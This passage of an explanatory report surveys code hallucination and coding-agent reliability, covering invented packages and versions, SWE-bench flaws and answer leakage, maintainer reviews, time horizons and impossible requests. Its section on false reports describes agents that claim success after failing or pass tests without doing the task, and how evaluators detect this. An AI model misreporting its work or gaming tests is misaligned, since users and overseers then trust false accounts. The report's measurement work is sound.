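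Two other methods reduced the rates less. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the request lowered the two rates to 12.2% and 13.4%. Asking the models to check their own suggestions lowered DeepSeek's rate to 13.0% but barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call every package valid.

Djire and colleagues tested a similar way of supplying real names on eight small models in four languages. It lowered the rate of invented packages in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. They also scored how many of the suggested packages were relevant to the task, so that a model couldn't do well by suggesting nothing. Always choosing the most probable token gave the best average balance between avoiding invented packages and suggesting useful ones. They compared this with a temperature of 1, so the result fits the earlier finding that less randomness means fewer invented packages.

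In Rust, where the counting is less reliable, giving three open models real crate names changed their hallucination rates by −1.9 to +0.3 percentage points. Asking the models to check their work lowered the rates by 2 to 3 points.

### Invented versions and advice to change nothing

Models can recommend nonexistent versions of real packages. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* reports a test of this, though Sonatype sells the remedy it recommends. The company took about 37,000 package versions in use at its customers and asked seven models which version to upgrade to. It counted a recommendation as invented if the version wasn't in its registry. The resulting rates are for invented versions, so they aren't comparable with the rates for invented packages.

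Earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5, invented about one in four of their recommendations, compared with about one in 16 for the best newer model. Over the same period, the share of answers that advised no change rose from about 17% to about 33%. Sonatype concluded that the models had become more cautious without knowing more about versions.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because caution could explain most of the improvement but not all of it. If every additional "no change" answer had replaced an invention, the extra 16 points of caution would have cut the invention rate from 25% to 9%, but the best model reached about 6%. The newer models may also have had an easier test, because the package versions came from software that Sonatype scanned in mid-2025, and a model with later training data would know more of the possible upgrades.

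Sonatype also warns that advice to change nothing leaves security flaws in place. The most cautious models left 800 to 900 serious flaws in packages they advised people not to change. But 93 to 95% of the "no change" answers were for packages without known flaws, where making no change is often sensible. When Sonatype applied all of each model's recommendations, about 5,300 serious flaws remained with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and about 4,100 with Claude Opus 4.6. By that count, the newer model gave safer advice overall, although elsewhere on the same page Sonatype gives larger totals and calls GPT-5 the strongest model.

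In a further test, Sonatype gave GPT-5 Nano, a very small model, a tool for looking up versions and their known flaws. On 397 difficult packages, the tool cut the share of invented versions from 88.9% to 6.8%. Sonatype had chosen more than half of these packages because GPT-5 Nano had already invented versions for them, so 88.9% is higher than its usual rate. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 invented 32.0%, but it and the other larger models had no lookup tool. The test shows that current registry data can make up for a small model's lack of knowledge, but not that the data has to come from Sonatype.

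## 2023 to 2026: Repository tasks and agents' reports of their own work

In most of the tests described so far, a model writes a single function or a short program. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large projects that other people wrote, where the hard part may be finding which of several hundred files to edit. In 2023, researchers began testing models on whole repositories, meaning all the files of a project and the history of changes to them.

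### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue, such as a bug report, with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and must edit the files, often several at once.

A model's solution counts only if it passes every test in two hidden sets, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the code handles the issue correctly. The second set contains regression tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass after it, so they catch changes that break something else.

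The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45. Part of the difficulty came from the benchmark. Some issues were too vague to act on, some tests accepted only one of several correct fixes, and other tests failed because of the machine they ran on. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three people reading each one, and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard test for coding agents. Epoch AI points out that it mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

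By early 2025, leading models could solve 40 to 52% of the Verified tasks, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. These figures cannot be compared directly with Claude 2's, because Verified leaves out many of the unfair problems.

METR's own study allows a cleaner comparison of releases because it used attempts that Epoch AI had collected from five models with the same harness. However, it covers only 95 of the 500 tasks.

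| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66% |

The models at the bottom of the table clearly did better than the one at the top. The last three are within three tasks of each other, too close to rank.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

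When progress on Verified slowed, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details not mentioned in the issue. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote as part of the fix, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. For example, one task described only the last of three issues that a pull request had fixed in the mathematics library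 SymPy, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best models were already within three points of that in February 2026.

Some models had been trained on information that helped them solve the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months. Contamination did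 not necessarily cause that rise, since earlier models may have reproduced some of the same answers from their training data.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifying number, Gemini recited one fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used a second model to check that it had not revealed too much.

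The test shows that the answers had leaked into all three models, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected for each model. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores "increasingly" reflect exposure to the benchmark is therefore plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation before the end of the year, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks also, using an automated filter that flagged 286 for closer review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a panel of five engineers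 per task judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed, but the benchmark has only 531 sound tasks by the first count and 482 by the second. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix were the main problem in about 30 tasks according to the agents and about 69 according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with misleading instructions, missing requirements or overly strict tests. It may have inferred what the tests required from nearby code, or remembered it. The 80.3% is therefore an unreliable measure of how often the model fixes things properly, and could be too high or too low.

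No single benchmark has clearly taken over. OpenAI has asked for new ones that experienced developers write from scratch. Epoch AI combines several software engineering benchmarks into one index, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An index like this can rank models even when individual benchmarks are nearly full, but nobody can convert it into an error rate. Epoch AI has also tried six current models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

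### Working patches that maintainers would reject

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one human contributors have to meet. Maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches (sets of code changes) to merge, and they may refuse one that works. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches from the five models in the table above. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

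The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would. They could not run the project's automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which it had not asked the agents to write. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their projects' past decisions, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

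After that adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did, compared with 35 points lower without it. The five models passed the tests on 56% of tasks on average, so the unadjusted gap implies that maintainers would have merged patches for about 21% of tasks. That is roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

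METR's margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be from 55 to 81%. Repeating the adjustment with those two values gives a gap of about 18 to 30 points, so the finding still holds.

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch:

- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
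- The patch broke other code.
- The patch did not actually fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.

The last two are code errors that the hidden tests missed. The mix of failures changed between releases in ways that a leaderboard would have shown almost none of. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't do what the task required. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality, and most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newest Claude models but wrote noticeably poorer code.

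Maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

In its audit, OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions, but when METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, they found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 issues. Much of this difference comes from the samples. With 27 issues, the true share could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that were hard for o3. The results also differ because OpenAI asked whether a correct solution could fail, while METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge, and the maintainers rejected most of the patches that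 passed.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. It adds that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rate for today's models is unknown.

### Time horizons

A benchmark score also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon lets the difficulty vary. It is an estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

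METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result.
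3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks.

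GPT-5's two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which implies that b is about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. It also suggests that GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability on tasks that take a person about half a minute, though that is far outside the range where the curve is reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

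The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with that last group. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster.

### Better models and longer tasks

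The curve also shows how a model can improve greatly while its users see just as many failures. Suppose an older model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a newer one has 12 hours, with b at 0.8 for both.

| Time the task takes a person | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 93% |
| 3 hours | 42% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 19% | 50% |

The newer model is better at every task length. But people who gave the older model half-hour tasks will probably give the newer one longer tasks. If they move to three-hour tasks, one attempt in four still fails. Each failure may also take longer to fix, because there is more code to check and more work to redo.

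A company that counts failed tasks could conclude that the new model is no more reliable than the old one. That would be true of the company's own experience but wrong as a comparison of the models. Counting failures separately for each length of task would show the improvement.

### The latest horizons

The table's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts o3 at about 110 minutes, while tdo lists it at 92. The Claude Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information.

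| Model | METR added or updated its estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 to 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. There were still few long tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

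METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Cotra, a METR researcher, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, which is well below a working week.

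Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

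*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for a model equally well at every length. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line relationship between time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for these systems than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress since 2025 look more impressive and earlier progress somewhat less so.

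METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and mostly with results that a program can score. The November update includes some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

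### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can measure agents' success on tasks their own staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that its internal agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

Results varied widely around the 46% average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The average is therefore a poor guide for a team that mostly writes inference code.

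The doubling since March is also hard to attribute to the models alone, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the model hadn't changed. Or they may have handed over harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

The 46% is far below what METR's results would suggest. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's, it should succeed at about 89% of three-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and finds that horizons projected from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's.

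Naam concludes that the benchmark trend greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it arises because the task times come from people who differ in how well they know the code. METR times people who are new to a project, and says that someone familiar with the code would be faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer, so it would count as a longer task on METR's scale. Naam's figures also start from horizons that other people extrapolated from general benchmark scores, not from METR's direct measurements. The rest of the gap probably reflects unclear goals and results that are hard to check, which METR's original tasks mostly avoid.

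### False reports of completed work

So far, a failure has meant wrong or incomplete work, but whether the agent reports the failure matters just as much. If an agent stops and reports that two tests still fail, the user knows about the problem, but if it reports that everything passes, the user may merge the code.

SWE-bench scores only the code, so an agent that admits failure and one that falsely claims success both earn zero. To measure false reports, researchers have to compare the agent's final message with what happened. They can check the command log to see whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run, and what the results were. To check a claim that the work is finished, they need to verify the outcome independently.

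As with invented packages, the result depends on the rate's denominator. Suppose an older agent fails at 50 of 100 tasks and falsely reports success on 20 of those failures, while a newer one fails at 20 and falsely reports success on 10, and both report their real successes correctly.

| Measure | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| False reports as a share of all tasks | 20% | 10% |
| False reports as a share of failures | 40% | 50% |
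| Share of success reports that are false | 29% | 11% |

The newer agent misreports a larger share of its failures, but its reports of success are more reliable because it fails less often. The last row matters most to a user deciding whether to believe a report. The reliability of success reports can also fall without any change in the model. If users give the newer agent longer tasks, so that it again fails at half of them, and it still misreports half of its failures, a third of its success reports will be false, a higher share than for the older agent.

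A fair comparison of two releases therefore needs to use the same tasks for both. A test with only tasks the agent can't complete would hold the failure rate constant and isolate how the agent behaves when it fails. It wouldn't measure how often users receive a false report in normal work.

An agent can also produce false evidence of success by passing a task's tests without doing what the task asked. ImpossibleBench measures how often this happens by giving agents tests that no solution following the task's instructions could pass, so the best possible score is zero. Passes on the flawed SWE-bench tasks are harder to interpret, since a model might have remembered the answer or guessed an unstated requirement.

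The same behaviour will inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks unless evaluators guard against it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious passes in its time-horizon runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. Any false passes they miss still count as successes and lengthen the model's measured time horizon.

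## 2024 to 2026: Impossible requests and rarely used libraries

Impossible requests also help researchers count hallucinations separately from ordinary errors. The first studies of code hallucination instead gave models tasks that had correct solutions, then classified the programs that failed.

### The first taxonomies

*CodeHalu* (2024) divided failures into four types: mapping (misunderstanding data types and structures), naming (losing track of information or lacking outside knowledge), resource (ignoring limits on computing resources) and logic (faulty reasoning about the code). Many of these failures would count as code errors rather than hallucinations in this report, because a program that runs out of memory, for example, may use only real functions.

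Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, studied larger projects. They gave six models 230 Python tasks from real repositories and generated ten programs per task with each model. Annotators compared the failed programs with the correct solutions and found conflicts with the task's requirements, with facts about libraries and functions, and with the rest of the project. Conflicts with the requirements were the most common for every model, but this category includes missing features, slow code and poor style, which don't involve making anything up.

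On a solvable task, it can be hard to tell why a program failed. If a program calls a function that the project doesn't contain, the model may have invented the function or left out a definition it was going to write. If a program sorts a table by the wrong column, the model may have misread the instructions or had wrong information about how the library works.

Some researchers still don't separate hallucinations from other errors. *CodeTD* (2026), a paper on predicting failures before the code runs, counts any functionally incorrect program as a hallucination, so its hallucination rate is the same as an error rate. About 78% of the incorrect programs had logical errors, meaning their output wasn't what the prompt asked for.

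### Requests that nobody can meet

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests by hand, each with a note explaining what is wrong with it. They sent the requests to 17 open-weight models ranging from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The sizes of the last two groups below are calculated from the published rates.

- 118 requests ask for something that theory rules out. One asks for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. This is impossible because an exact count needs more memory as the number of different items grows.
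- About 106 name something that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as a package, a compiler option or a language feature.
- About 46 contain other traps, such as a misspelled package name or a classic problem with one condition changed.

Another 91 requests were controls, each a trap request with a small change that made it possible to fulfill, such as a real package in place of a fictional one. A model that refused every request would never hallucinate, but it would fail all the controls.

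Across the 270 requests, 54% of the answers were hallucinations, 31% were refusals and 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled name. Hallucination rates for individual models ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The 46 or so requests with other traps rarely caused hallucinations, and many of them have a good answer. Without them, the average hallucination rate rises to just over 61%.

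The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests in total, so they could probably refuse more often without becoming much less useful.

### What the hallucinations looked like

Dasu and colleagues labelled each hallucination in three ways. One label recorded whether it violates a permanent truth or a temporary one. Code that claims to decide whether any program will stop violates a permanent truth, because no program can ever do this. Code that imports a package that doesn't exist violates a temporary one, because someone could later publish a package with that name.

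They also recorded when each fault would be discovered. About 47% of the hallucinations would fail when someone tried to install, import or call the invented item. Another 43% used only real packages and functions and could run, but a comment, a name or the explanation made a false claim. This second kind made up 80% of the hallucinations about theoretical impossibilities and 18% of those about things that don't exist. The 18% arose because a model sometimes wrote ordinary code and attached the fictional name to it, which a registry lookup would not catch.

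The remaining label describes how the model behaved.

| Behaviour | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Gave complete code with no caveat | 66% |
| Warned of a problem, then wrote the code anyway | 19% |
| Quietly solved a different task or dropped a requirement | 13% |
| Gave placeholders, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% |

One request named a fictional npm package for loading settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 attributed another fictional package to Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check that it exists.

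Models that hallucinated less tended to give warnings with more of their hallucinations. The three models that hallucinated least gave warnings with 29% of them, compared with only 4% for CodeLlama and CodeGemma, the two oldest models with high hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to refuse. But the trend wasn't quite statistically significant, and the labels for the models' behaviour are less reliable than the other labels. A human reviewer and the labelling model agreed on the behaviour in only 67% of the cases they both called hallucinations.

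### What larger models recognise

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but the improvement was smaller for things that don't exist.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Things that don't exist | Fictional npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
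| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Dasu and colleagues didn't test why, but a likely reason is that the two kinds of request need different knowledge. Famous impossibility results appear in many textbooks and papers, and a model that has learned one can apply it to many requests. No general rule shows that a well-formed package name is unused. A model would have to remember something close to the registry's full list, and even then someone could have published the package after the model's training data ended.

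Two other results fit this explanation. Among the theoretical requests, the models did best on those involving well-known limits. They also avoided hallucinating on 86% of requests with a misspelled package name, where they only had to recognise the correct name.

The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The 120-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 20-billion-parameter one on requests about theory (26% against 30%) but no better on requests about things that don't exist (80% against 79%). The comparison across all 17 models is less reliable, partly because the 12 smaller ones ran in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy and the five larger ones did not.

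MiniMax-M3 was the main exception. It hallucinated on 31% of the requests for things that don't exist, but it gave no answer to 28 of the 361 requests, including eight controls, because its reasoning reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. With a limit eight times as high, it answered 23 of the 28.

### Whether newer models do better

Dasu and colleagues analysed the effect of model size but not of release year. Their published results allow a rough check of the effect of year. The average hallucination rate falls from 78% for 2023 models to 34% for 2026 models, but all the 2023 models are small and all the 2026 models have at least 30 billion parameters. The next table separates size from year, with the number of models in brackets.

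| Model size | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 78% (2) | 77% (2) | – | – |
| 14 to 32 billion | – | 37% (1) | 60% (5) | 35% (2) |
| 80 billion or more | – | – | 50% (2) | 34% (3) |

Models from 2026 did better than models of similar size from 2025, but there is no steady trend. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, from 2024, beat every model from 2025 and one of the two mid-sized models from 2026. Its successor, Qwen3-Coder 30B, did worse, at 56%, but it uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The next release, Qwen3-Coder-Next, scored 27%. It has 80 billion parameters and also uses 3 billion at a time.

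Models released in 2026 also seem to have improved little on requests for fictional packages. Among the five largest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss 120B, both from 2025, hallucinated on all 22 requests for fictional npm packages and Rust crates, and MiniMax-M3 did so on half. The five models' average hallucination rate was 85%, so the other two, both from 2026, must have averaged about 88%.

### How the wording changes the result

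Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. On 33 of the requests, at least 16 of the 17 models failed.

Each request opened in one of ten styles. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43 to 44% of those that sounded like a quick question or came from someone learning the language. The gap is about 21 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Because each request appeared in only one style, some of the gap could come from the requests themselves. If the effect is real, tools that turn work tickets directly into prompts may hallucinate more often than chat assistants.

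The models went along with 94% of the requests for fictional JavaScript packages on npm, 87% of those for Rust crates and 63% of those for Python modules. But on ordinary prompts in 2026, models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript. The first test measures how often models accept a made-up name rather than how often they invent one, so the two results are compatible. The npm rate also comes from only 12 requests, so it depends heavily on how convincing those 12 names were.

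### Rarely used libraries and languages

Models also hallucinate on requests that can be fulfilled, especially about obscure subjects. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 opening questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One question asks for five Scala libraries that keep a group of computers in sync by a particular method. Another language model wrote a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each model gave three answers per conversation and 600 in total.

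An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained at least one of three things:

- an instruction to install a package or version that doesn't exist
- an import of a package or function that doesn't exist
- a call to an invented function, or a real function with an invented argument

Invented function calls were more common than invented imports or installations. Fan and colleagues suggest that function names and other prominent details appear all over the web, while details of a function's behavior often appear only in its full documentation.

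The table shows the share of answers with a hallucination.

| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 47.3% | 63.3% | 62.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 34.7% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 48.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 11.3% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
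| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 22.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and did better in every language. The overall drop of 13.5 points is too large to be chance, even if the three answers in each conversation are counted as one. The six-point drop in Python is less certain because, with 150 answers per language, the margin of error is about 10 points. Part of the improvement may come from newer training data, since GPT-5.2's data runs to August 2025 and GPT-5's to September 2024.

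The largest gains were in Scala and Elixir, which are much less widely used than Python. GPT-5's rate was 33 points higher in Elixir than in Python. The gap was 21 points for GPT-5.2, but the best models of late 2025 had much smaller gaps, at 5 points for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

Reasoning lowered the GPT models' rates in the other three languages but not in Python, where both releases did 6 to 7 points worse with it. Each of these differences could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse overall with reasoning, at 74.6% compared with 67.8% without it. In the legal part of the study, models that reasoned more gave longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for mistakes. The same may be true of code.

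Web search halved the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning but didn't help Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's rate rose by 3.3 points overall and from 23.3% to 32.0% in Elixir, but both rises are within the margin of error, so search may have made no difference to its code. Search clearly reduced Claude's rate on research questions, from 84.0% to 29.6%.

In the study's legal, medical and research conversations, hallucinations became more common with each answer, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. Hallucinations became less common in coding conversations, which tended to start with a broad request and narrow to one function or bug, leaving the models fewer details to invent.

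Fan and colleagues also asked short factual questions about artworks and research papers. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was fictional than when it was real but obscure. This seems to contradict the results for fictional packages, but the tests differed. Fan and colleagues used questions, which produced fewer hallucinations than work requests in Dasu and colleagues' test, and most of their models were larger commercial ones. A fictional package name can also consist entirely of familiar parts, so it may look more like something in the model's training data.

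### Questions about existing code

Programmers also ask assistants to explain existing code. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this with 15 questions based on reviewers' comments in 13 open-source projects. One question is about a C++ program that looks up a value with the function `at` instead of the usual square brackets. Square brackets add an entry if the key is missing, so C++ doesn't allow them in a method declared to change nothing.

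The researchers spent an average of 12 hours writing the marking scheme for each question. They deducted more for false statements than for omissions and asked every model each question three times. The average score was 60%, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 69%. But no model gave fully correct answers to more than two questions in all three attempts.

On average, models made false statements in response to 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 did so on six of the 15 and OpenAI's o3 on ten. False statements here include any incorrect or fabricated information about the project or a library, so many may be mistakes about real code rather than inventions.

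Fifteen questions are too few for detailed comparisons. Grok 4's score wasn't significantly higher than those of the next 12 models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 67.0% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, scored 68.5%, a difference too small to show which release was better. Models did worst in Python, the reverse of Fan and colleagues' result, but each language had only five questions, and the Python ones may have been harder.

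### How reliable the judges are

Mohammed and colleagues marked every answer by hand because LLM judges (language models that label other models' answers) were less reliable. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the three human markers scored 0.991 and an LLM judge scored 0.709. In some cases the judge's error exceeded 20%.

Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge and got better results, probably because its task was easier. They gave it the note explaining what was wrong with each request, and it only had to choose between a hallucination, a refusal and a correct answer. One researcher labelled 138 answers without seeing the judge's labels, then re-examined every disagreement. The final labels matched the judge's on 94% of the answers. Reconsidering only the disagreements may have raised this figure a little.

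| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

Most of the disagreements were about controls in which a model used a real package but invented one of its functions. The counts suggest that the researcher accepted these answers and the judge didn't. The judge may have been right, because an invented function is a hallucination by the study's definition.

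How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on the rate it is measuring. If h is the true hallucination rate, r the share of hallucinations the judge catches and f the share of other answers it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = r × h + f × (1 − h)

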